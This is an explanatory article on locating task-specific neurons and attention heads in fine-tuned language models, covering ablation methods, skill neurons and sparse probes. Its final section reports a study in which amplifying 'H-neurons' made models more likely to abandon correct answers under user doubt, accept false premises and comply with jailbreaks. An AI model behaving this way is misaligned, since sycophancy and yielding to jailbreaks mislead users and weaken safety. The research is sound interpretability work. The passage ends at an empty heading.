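# Task-specific neurons and attention heads in fine-tuned language models

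## Neurons, attention heads and the tests used to locate a skill in them

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly every current model is a transformer, which alternates attention layers and feed-forward layers. Developers pretrain a model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower task or a particular way of answering. Task-specific neurons and attention heads are small parts of the model on which one ability appears to depend, such as judging the sentiment of a review, writing in French or recalling a country's capital. If an ability were located in a few hundred such parts, an engineer could remove it, strengthen it or copy it into another model without changing the rest.

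### Neurons and attention heads

A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text. In RoBERTa-base, an English model from 2019, the vector has 768 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

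A feed-forward layer treats each token separately. If x is the vector that enters, the layer's output is

f(xK + b)V

where K and V are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants (biases), and f is a simple function that lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. Many models add one more constant at the end. A neuron is one column of K, the matching entry of b and the matching row of V. Call them k, b and v for a single neuron. Its activation is the single number a = f(x·k + b), and its contribution to the stream is a times v. The input weights k thus settle when the neuron is active, the output weights v settle what it adds, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, use this definition and point out that other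 researchers give the name "neuron" to one entry of the running vector, which is a different object.

RoBERTa-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, a model family Meta released in 2023, and about 2.29 million in the 70-billion-weight version. "One percent of neurons" therefore means a few hundred units in one study and more than twenty thousand in another. In LLaMA models, each neuron also has a second set of input weights, which produces a number that multiplies f(x·k). Tang and colleagues take f(x·k) alone as the activation. Setting it to zero still silences the neuron because the product is then zero.

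Attention heads move information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head first multiplies the vector of every token it can draw on by a matrix to get a "value" for that token. It then takes a weighted average of the values, giving larger weights to tokens that match a query computed from the current token's vector. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer are independent and additive, so it makes sense to ask what happens when one is removed. Models have far fewer heads than neurons. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 144 heads.

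### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning involves separate choices about what signal drives the training and which of the model's numbers the training may change. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a set of written answers that the model is trained to produce with higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations by hired writers, then reinforcement learning with a score learned from human rankings.

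Full fine-tuning may alter every weight in the model, while prompt tuning and adapters leave all the original weights, including each neuron's, unchanged. Prompt tuning places a few artificial token vectors, the soft prompt, in front of the input and, as *PEFT-Bench* (2025) defines it, trains only those. Adapters, which come from *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), are small new layers that the developer inserts between the original ones and trains. BitFit trains only the biases, so it leaves k and v alone but can shift b, which can change how readily a neuron becomes active.

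LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is harder to classify. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA, so its effective weights change even though the stored W does not. The original experiments adapted only attention matrices, which left the neurons' weights unchanged. LoRA has since come to be used on feed-forward layers too. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, found that LoRA performs better when applied to all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and that attention-only LoRA does worse even with the same number of trainable weights. For a recent LoRA model, one should therefore assume that the neurons' effective weights have changed.

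When full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged, this does not show that it affected only a small part of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after training and found 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted with more care about numerical precision and found 36% to 92% and 0.6% to 18.8%. Much of the difference between the two methods is due to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning takes very small steps, that the usual 16-bit format cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, and that the effect disappears when training runs in full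 32-bit precision. Unchanged weights also do not imply unchanged neurons. A neuron in RoBERTa-base has 1,536 input and output weights, so if training changed a tenth of all weights, evenly spread, about 150 would change in every neuron.

### Ways of disabling a unit

Ablating a unit means disabling its activation while the model runs, which experimenters do in several ways. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average over a reference set of texts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Noise ablation adds random numbers to the activation. Wang and colleagues draw theirs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, which disrupts neurons with small activations far more than those with large ones. Resample ablation replaces the activation with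 the one the unit had on another text.

Zero ablation may set a unit to a value it never normally takes. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 2 and 4 on all ordinary text and averages 3. Its information lies in the variation around 3, while the constant part, 3 times v, is always in the stream, and later layers were trained with it there. Zero ablation removes both. The later layers then receive a sum unlike anything in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason why zeroing an irrelevant component can do damage. Attention heads are especially prone to this problem because their averaging weights always sum to one, so a head nearly always adds something. Mean ablation keeps the constant part.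 Its limitation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) observes, is that it deletes only what varies across the reference texts, so anything they all share survives.

How much it matters whether a unit is set to zero or to its mean depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured performance drops under both methods and found correlations between them of 0.988 to 0.999 in five families of models whose units average close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean.

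When ablating attention heads, a programming error can affect the results more than the choice of replacement value. Standard code joins the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when every number in the slice already mixes contributions from all the heads. In GPT-2 small, the effects this program measured had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

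### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Located units are the neurons or heads that a method picks out for a task. They are necessary if performance on the task falls when the experimenter disables them. They are sufficient if adding them alone to a model that lacks the skill gives it the skill. Some researchers use a milder test of sufficiency, keeping the units on in the trained model and turning everything else off. The units are specific if disabling them harms the target task much more than other tasks.

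These tests can give different results, as an invented example shows. A fine-tuned model sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It also tells sports articles from political ones with 90% accuracy. The pretrained model it came from scores 52% on the reviews. A method locates 100 neurons for the review task, and the experimenter compares them with 100 neurons drawn at random from the same layers, averaging over many draws.

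| Intervention | Accuracy with the 100 located neurons | Accuracy with 100 random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate them, test on reviews (90% before) | 60% | 88% |
| Ablate them, test on sport or politics (90% before) | 62% | 88% |
| Copy their fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model, test on reviews (52% before) | 54% | 53% |

The located neurons are necessary for the review task, since performance drops 30 points when they are removed and only 2 when an equal number of random neurons are. They are not specific to it, because removing them also lowers performance on the other task by 28 points. Nor are they sufficient, since copying their weights into the pretrained model helps hardly more than copying random ones. Neurons that every task relies on, perhaps because they keep the residual stream in a range that later layers can use, would produce the same results. An experimenter who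 ran only the first test would report them as sentiment neurons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much the same pattern in real models. They score necessity as the accuracy under random ablation minus the accuracy under targeted ablation, divided by the intact accuracy. For the reviews above, this gives (88 − 60)/90, or 0.31. For specificity, they measure how much more performance on a task falls when its own units are ablated than when units located for other tasks are ablated. Across six tasks and five models, units the size of an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer were mostly necessary, but the specificity gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the units were located. Single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, typically only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example of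 a task also mattered in at least half of the examples.

These tests depend on a fair random control. Early layers tend to be more fragile than late ones, so comparing early units with random units from the whole model may make them look more important than they are. Huang therefore ran two controls of 1,000 draws each for five heads that seemed important for copying a repeated word, using examples that were not used to choose the heads. Ablating one of the five heads at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for a random head and 0.051 for a random head from the same layers. This effect was clear, but the evidence that it was specific to copying was weaker. The comparison with an arithmetic task gave a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which studies models that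 also take images, matches each control head on attention to the image as well as on layer.

Comparisons with matched random controls have limits. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the located group in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. It included most of the heads in 17 layers, which left too few others there for a separate control set with the same spread over layers. In GPT-Neo, the damage for layer-matched random heads was 97.1% by the study's measure, which left almost no room for the located heads to score higher. The margin can also be small when neither group has much effect. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation reduced performance by an average of 7.88% for the located units and 5.82% for random units.

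The performance measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right to begin with, so its accuracy could not fall. On the copying task, where accuracy was 99.5%, a head could lose much of its influence without changing any answer. Huang therefore used log-probability, which measures how confident the model is in the right token. Even so, a small drop does not prove that a unit is unused. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in their survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that when two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a great deal.

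### Units that fine-tuning found and units that it made

Fine-tuning may have played no part in forming a unit found in a fine-tuned model. Prompt tuning changes no neuron's weights, so the "skill neurons" of Wang and colleagues, whose activations predict the right label, had the same input and output weights before anyone trained a prompt. Their activations may still be new, since the soft prompt feeds new vectors into the network. Adapters can also shift activations throughout a model whose original weights are frozen. After full fine-tuning, a neuron may be doing the same job as before, it may have kept nearly the same weights but now receive different input from the layers below, or training may have rewritten it. Ablation in the fine-tuned model gives the same result in all three cases. Telling them apart requires measuring the same unit in the pretrained model too and, ideally, restoring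 its old weights in the fine-tuned model to see whether the skill disappears.

Researchers can test a set of located units by disabling them and checking whether the model loses the skill or can still perform the task. They can also transplant the units, for instance by copying their fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model (grafting), and check whether the skill transfers. Comparing the located units with an equal number of other units shows whether they contribute more to the fine-tuned model's performance.

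## Neurons whose activity predicts the task label

To ablate the neurons behind a skill, an experimenter must first find them among the 36,864 in RoBERTa-base. One way is to record their activity. If a neuron helps to judge sentiment, its activation should differ between positive and negative reviews, and that activation alone should be enough to guess the label. Wang and colleagues searched for such neurons in 2022 and called them skill neurons.

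### How a neuron gets its score

The method begins with prompt tuning. RoBERTa learned by filling in masked words, so Wang and colleagues framed each task as predicting a masked word. They put the masked word and a soft prompt of 127 tokens in front of every review, and tuned the prompt until the model predicted "Positive" or "Negative" to match the review's label.

Next they took one neuron and one of the 127 prompt tokens. The neuron's activation at that token varies from review to review, because attention heads carry information from the review to the token. Its average over the training reviews served as a threshold. On separate validation reviews, an activation above the threshold counted as a prediction of "positive" and one below it as "negative". If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the neuron's score on that token is

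Pred = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

A neuron that predicts 10% of reviews correctly is as informative as one that predicts 90% correctly, since its predictions can be reversed. Wang and colleagues trained the prompt five times from different random starts. They took the neuron's score on its best prompt token in each run and averaged the five scores to get its predictivity. The skill neurons are those with the highest predictivity, with no fixed cut-off.

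Suppose a neuron's activation on one prompt token averages 1.0 over the training set. On four positive validation reviews it is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3, and on four negative ones it is 0.7, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1. The rule correctly classifies only the positive review at 1.3 and the negative one at 0.7, so Acc is 0.25 and Pred is 0.75. If no other token does better, the neuron's score for this training run is 0.75. If its scores for the other four runs are 0.875, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.875, its predictivity is the average of all five, 0.80.

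Measuring at a prompt token gives one number per review, however long the review is. Earlier researchers averaged a neuron's activation over the words of the input or took the maximum. Wang and colleagues tried both methods and found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

One threshold can separate only two classes, so tasks with three labels have to be split. In MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wang and colleagues scored neurons once on telling entailment from contradiction and once on telling neutral pairs from the rest, then took half of the skill neurons from each ranking. They split TweetEval, which sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral, the same way. They kept only two of the 4 topics in AG News (business and sport) and two of the 14 in DBpedia (companies and athletes),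 which made both tasks very easy.

### One neuron against the whole model

The table gives accuracies in percent for the seven tasks. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For TweetEval and MNLI, the "best neuron" is two neurons, the top one from each half of the task, combined by a small trained classifier. The last two columns come from tests without tuning.

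| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Best neuron, tuned prompt | Best neuron, random prompt | Best neuron, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval (3 labels) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI (3 labels) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News (2 topics) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
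| DBpedia (2 topics) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

On all five two-label tasks, a single neuron's accuracy comes within half a percentage point of the whole model's. Luck cannot explain this, even though the method picks the best of many candidates. On SST-2, pairing each of 36,864 neurons with each of 127 tokens gives about 4.7 million candidates. If all of them guessed at random on the 13,470 validation reviews, the best would be right about 52% of the time.

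TweetEval is the exception, with 56.0% against 70.0%, and even 56.0% may overstate how well the neurons predict the label. Wang and colleagues compare it with a guessing rate of 33.3%, but the neurons of an untrained network reached 48.3%. The standard deviation over five trials was 0.0, as would be expected if the classifier always gave the most common label. If so, the skill neurons are about eight points more accurate than always guessing that label.

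Wang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons were just detecting particular words. When they had the model answer with random words instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the ranking of neurons hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. They also ranked words by how strongly they activated the top SST-2 neuron and by how closely they matched its input weights, and concluded that the words at the top and bottom convey no sentiment. But the bottom words include "bogus", "sham", "unnatural", "repression" and "abusers", so this neuron may respond partly to negative vocabulary.

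### Adding noise to the skill neurons

A neuron's activity can correlate with the task label even if the model doesn't need that neuron for the task. To test whether the model needs its skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added the random noise described earlier to more and more neurons, either starting with the most predictive or in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster when they started with the most predictive neurons.

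Random neurons are a weak control here. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) found in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* that highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, and Wang and colleagues do not report matching the random neurons to them by layer. The noise distorts small activations most, so it may also have affected the two groups differently.

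Two further comparisons are more persuasive. In the first, disturbing the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB lowered accuracy on TweetEval, another sentiment task, much more than disturbing the top neurons for unrelated tasks did. Across the seven tasks, neurons generally mattered more for tasks of the same type as those whose labels they predicted. Neuron rankings were also more similar between tasks of the same type, especially in the upper layers. Fragile neurons that every task needs would not produce this pattern.

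The second used another measure of selectivity. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, the 2018 study of image-recognition networks, had found that units which respond selectively to one class matter no more than other units. Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by that study's selectivity index and also found that adding noise to the most selective neurons did no more harm than adding it to random ones, whereas adding it to the most predictive neurons did more. The two studies disagree largely because they score neurons differently.

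The pruning experiment comes closer to testing sufficiency. In the top nine of the 12 layers, Wang and colleagues left only the 2% most predictive neurons active and fixed the other 98% at their average activation. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector every time, so they could delete its weights and add that vector to the layer's constants. The model shrank to 66.6% of its original size and ran 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast on a processor.

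The pruned model lost 2.5 points on SST-2, 4.0 on IMDB, 4.7 on QNLI and 6.8 on MNLI. On TweetEval and the two topic tasks it stayed within about a point of the original. This is impressive for roughly 550 active neurons across nine layers, but the model also kept all its attention heads and its first three feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues also trained a new prompt for the pruned model, which could have helped it adapt. They do not report results for a model pruned to a random 2% of neurons, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on choosing skill neurons.

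### Whether the neurons predate the tuning

The skill neurons' weights existed before the soft prompt. Wang and colleagues go further and claim that the neurons acquired their skills in pretraining and that the soft prompt only reveals those skills. They offer two kinds of evidence.

To test the first claim, they repeated the search with untuned prompts, some of them random vectors and others ordinary written instructions. They also searched a randomly initialised model as an untrained baseline. The claim holds very well for topics. The best neuron tells business from sport with 96.0% accuracy under a random prompt, against 62.7% in the untrained network. The claim holds partly for film reviews. The 78.1% accuracy on SST-2 without prompt tuning must come from pretraining, since the untrained network reaches only 52.8%, but tuning the prompt adds another 13.5 points.

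On MNLI the evidence is weak. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the best neurons score 39.8% with a random prompt, 40.5% with a written one, and 74.7% with a tuned one. On TweetEval a random prompt does no better than the untrained network. On these two tasks, neurons seem to separate the labels only with a tuned prompt. The table also doesn't show whether the same neurons are best with and without tuning, because each column reports the best neuron for that condition.

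The second kind of evidence comes from models that Wang and colleagues adapted by other means, training adapters for some and only the biases for others (BitFit). They then added noise to the neurons they had found with soft prompts. Accuracy again fell faster than when they added noise to random neurons, and the neurons again mattered most for tasks of their own type. Soft prompts, adapters and shifted biases change the network in different ways, so it is unlikely that all three would depend on the same neurons unless pretraining had already made those neurons useful for the task. This supports the claim better than the random prompts do, but it is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, which can substantially change the neurons themselves.

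### Skill neurons on adversarial inputs

All of this work used one model and ordinary test data. Ackermann and Ohmer repeated it on RoBERTa-base and T5-base, a Google model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. They trained five soft prompts of 100 tokens for each of eight datasets. In T5, they could score neurons only in the encoder. Because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, the same noise would have affected the two models differently, so they set activations to zero instead of adding noise. In both models, zeroing the top-scoring 1% to 15% of neurons lowered accuracy much more than zeroing random neurons.

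Zeroing random neurons was a weaker control in T5 because most of its neurons are inactive at any moment, so many of the randomly chosen ones were already at zero. Zeroing the skill neurons also hurt T5 less than it hurt RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer think this may be because T5 stores information more redundantly.

They then tested the models on AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial examples. These are inputs changed slightly, for instance with a typo or a synonym, so that a model gets them wrong even though the meaning is the same. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 37.2% on detecting paraphrased questions and from 90.4% to 45.1% on QNLI. T5's accuracy dropped to 59.2% and 60.1% on the same two tasks. On SST-2, both models scored about 45%.

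T5 appeared to keep relying on its usual neurons when given adversarial data. Its neuron rankings on ordinary and adversarial versions of a task correlated at 0.57 to 0.84, while RoBERTa's correlations were close to zero. Zeroing the neurons found on ordinary data also reduced T5's performance on adversarial data more than zeroing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, it reduced performance no more than zeroing random neurons did, and sometimes less. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may withstand adversarial attacks better if they leave its skill neurons working.

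The suggestion rests on an uneven comparison of two models. AdvGLUE contains attacks built against BERT and RoBERTa models, so T5 faced examples designed to fool the other model. T5's inactive neurons also raise its correlations, because they rank low on every dataset, but the difference between the models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for this. T5's score of 59.2% on paraphrases is not clearly a success either, because always giving the most common label in that dataset would score about 59%.

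On the adversarial data, nearly every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. This is partly because the score cannot fall below 50% and takes the best of 100 tokens. But Ackermann and Ohmer found the same with plain neuron accuracy, which omits the step that reverses wrong predictions. Some neurons' activity apparently still predicted the label when the model gave the wrong answer.

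### Information that is present but unused

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already warned that a neuron can encode a label, in the sense that an outside observer can read the label from it, without the rest of the model using that information. For example, a neuron at a prompt token in one of RoBERTa's upper layers could carry a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the model, in which case it would predict the label almost perfectly but silencing it would have no effect.

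Antverg and Belinkov studied grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of the residual stream, so their figures do not apply to feed-forward neurons, but their argument does. They ranked the entries by three methods. Two used classifiers trained to predict the property, one linear and one Gaussian, which assumes bell-shaped distributions. The third required no training and compared each entry's average value over, for instance, past-tense and present-tense words.

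They then shifted each top entry from its average for one value of the property towards its average for the other, and looked at the words the model produced. If the model uses these entries for tense, "sleeps" should turn into "slept", not an unrelated word. The Gaussian method had found the best small sets of entries for prediction, but it usually did worst in this test. For Spanish gender in layer 12, changing its top 110 entries produced the same word in the other gender in 16% of cases. The simple comparison of averages reached 35% with 60 entries, although it was usually worse than both classifiers at prediction. So the entries that best predict a property are not always the ones the model uses to express it.

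They also found that the effect depends heavily on the kind of intervention. Moving 50 entries in layer 2 changed only the word's gender in 37% of cases. Setting the same 50 to zero never did this, and caused errors of any kind in only 1% of cases. They could usually zero about 400 of that layer's 768 entries without affecting the output.

The noise experiment of Wang and colleagues answers part of this objection. Noise in the skill neurons did more harm than noise in random neurons, so the model does use the skill neurons as a group, and the comparison between related and unrelated tasks suggests that the use is specific. But Wang and colleagues disturbed many neurons together, so the one neuron that reaches 91.6% on SST-2 may have no effect on the model's answer and only carry the same information as other neurons in the group that do. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the model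 reads the label from these neurons. Testing that would require pushing the neurons towards their values for negative reviews and checking whether the model's answer changes from "positive" to "negative".

### Tests in generative models

RoBERTa fills in blanks, whereas current chatbots generate text one token at a time. In such generative models, neuron activity can predict the correct label much more accurately than the model answers. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, applied the activation method of Wang and colleagues to Llama and Qwen models. They used written instructions instead of soft prompts and took a majority vote over a chosen set of neurons. On PAWS, a paraphrase recognition test, Llama2-7B answered correctly 52.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the vote of its neurons was correct 82.5% of the time. Llama3.1-8B scored 50.0% and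 its neurons 86.0%.

| Task | Llama2-7B's own answers | Vote of its neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 52.4 | 82.5 |
| Invented content (HaluEval) | 52.0 | 78.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 58.8 | 84.9 |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Facts in several languages (mLAMA) | 60.8 | 62.2 |

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because their vote was fitted to labelled examples while the model was given only an instruction. The neurons distinguish paraphrases from other pairs far better than the prompted model does, but the two perform almost equally well on common-sense and factual questions.

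Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga also asked whether the skill is confined to a few special neurons. Their version of the method uses gradients instead of activations. A neuron's gradient estimates how a small change in its activation would alter the probability of each answer. They ranked all the neurons of Llama2-7B and built a separate classifier from each successive group of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest groups did better than guessing. If almost any 64 neurons carry some information about the label, a high score is poor evidence that a neuron is special.

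Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), one of whom co-wrote the 2022 study, extended the original method more directly in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*. They used the 1.8-billion-weight version of Qwen 1.5. Because each token in a generative model can draw only on earlier ones, they placed the soft prompt after the input. They also replaced the accuracy score with a correlation between the neuron's activation and any number that can be assigned to an example, such as the model's error on it.

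Searching for neurons whose activation tracks the model's error can reveal a shortcut that nobody labelled in advance. In one study of multiple-choice arithmetic, the ten questions with the lowest activation of one such neuron were all multiplications that can be solved from the last digit. For example, 56510 × 52373 must end in 0, which may leave only one possible option. The neuron's activations differed clearly between questions with and without this shortcut. On a test of sentence inference, though, the correlations between activation and label were moderate. The tenth-best neuron reached 0.43, so a linear relation with its activation accounts for about 18% of the variation in the label. The study includes no ablations and leaves the question of cause to future work.

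Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also ablated neurons in generative models, but chose them differently. One method took the 100 most active neurons. Intervening on these changed accuracy by less than 1% on average in all three models tested, about as little as intervening on random neurons. In LLaMA 2-7B, silencing 100 neurons chosen by gradients instead cut accuracy by 42.1% of its original value. A neuron can therefore be very active on a task without affecting the answer. The skill-neuron score avoids selecting neurons merely for being active, because it measures how much their activity varies with the label.

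Li and colleagues also found neurons that reduce accuracy. Doubling the activations of 100 of them cut accuracy in the same model by 44.6%, and silencing them raised it by 10.8%. These neurons are easy to confuse with the low-Acc neurons that the max(Acc, 1 − Acc) step keeps, which Wang and colleagues compare to inhibitory neurons in the brain. But a neuron that is active on negative reviews gets a low Acc and may well help the model label those reviews correctly. The score measures only how well a neuron's activity separates the two labels, not whether the neuron helps or hinders the answer.

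The loss of accuracy from silencing neurons can also be modest in a fine-tuned generative model. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on several tasks and used gradients to identify the 10% of neurons most relevant to each, about 35,000 neurons. Silencing these neurons lowered average accuracy on six classification tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%, while silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 84.8%. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, silencing the most relevant neurons lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 84.6%.

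## Whether a sparse probe finds the only neurons that matter

Wang and colleagues scored each neuron separately, so if fifty neurons carry the same information about a label, all fifty rank high. A sparse probe is fitted to all the neurons together and keeps only those that improve its prediction enough. The resulting short list can omit neurons that carry the same information as the ones it includes.

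### How a sparse probe selects neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. The sparse probes discussed here use logistic regression. If x lists one number for each of D neurons, the probe estimates

Pr(label = 1) = σ(θ·x)

where θ holds one weight per neuron and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

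prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_D|)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1λ, the same as reducing it from 2.1 to 2, so weights that improve the predictions only slightly go to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the selected ones. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. Reducing a weight from 2.1 to 2 then lowers the penalty by 0.41λ, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01λ, so most weights shrink without reaching zero.

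Suppose neurons A and B have the same activation on every text, and the best predictions need a total weight of 2. The probe could put 2 on A and 0 on B, 1 on each, or 0 on A and 2 on B. All three give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2λ, so the choice among them depends on details of the fitting program. If B's values are always 5% larger than A's, a weight of about 1.90 on B gives the same predictions with a lower penalty. The probe then keeps B and drops A, although A is just as informative. An L2 penalty would keep both, because it is 2λ for two weights of 1 and 4λ for a single weight of 2. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but when two are strongly correlated, changing a few training examples can change which one the probe keeps.

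### Neurons that predict false answers

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible answer that is false. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to look for neurons that predict hallucination in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They sampled ten answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, then kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

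They scored each neuron by dividing the length of its contribution to the layer's output, a times v, by the length of the whole output. A contribution of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 scores 0.02. The score is the same whether the neuron adds v or subtracts it.

Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the answer words and, separately, over the other words of the response. They labeled the answer words of false responses as positive examples, and the answer words of true responses and all other words as negative. This makes the probe less likely to select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. They called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

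H-neurons are rare, making up 0.01% of all neurons in Gemma 3 4B, or about 35 of 348,160. To test the probe, Gao and colleagues sampled one response per question and used equal numbers of true and false responses. They also trained probes on the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracies in percent, first for the H-neurons and then for the random ones. "Invented things" are questions about medicines and other items that do not exist.

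| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
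| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

With a fourth dataset included, the H-neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things. Since the probe learned only from trivia, its success on biomedical questions suggests that it picked up something more general. However, random neurons are easy to beat, because the probe searched the whole model for the most informative set. The comparison doesn't show whether a second set, selected after excluding the first, would predict false answers equally well.

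### What scaling the H-neurons does

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0, which silences them, and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question, adopted invented facts from a passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or gave harmful information in response to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. These rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Going from 0 to 3 therefore raised the rates by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. They conclude that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it.

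The experiment supports this only weakly, because it includes no curve for random neurons. Results on two of the four measures could also have another explanation. A model counts as giving in to doubt when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, but damaged activations might also make this more common. In the test with invented facts, the prompt asks the model to answer from the passage, so a model that adopts those facts is following instructions. The trend also had exceptions, such as Gemma 3 4B, where the rate of giving in to doubt rose and then fell as the factor increased.

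### Evidence from the base models

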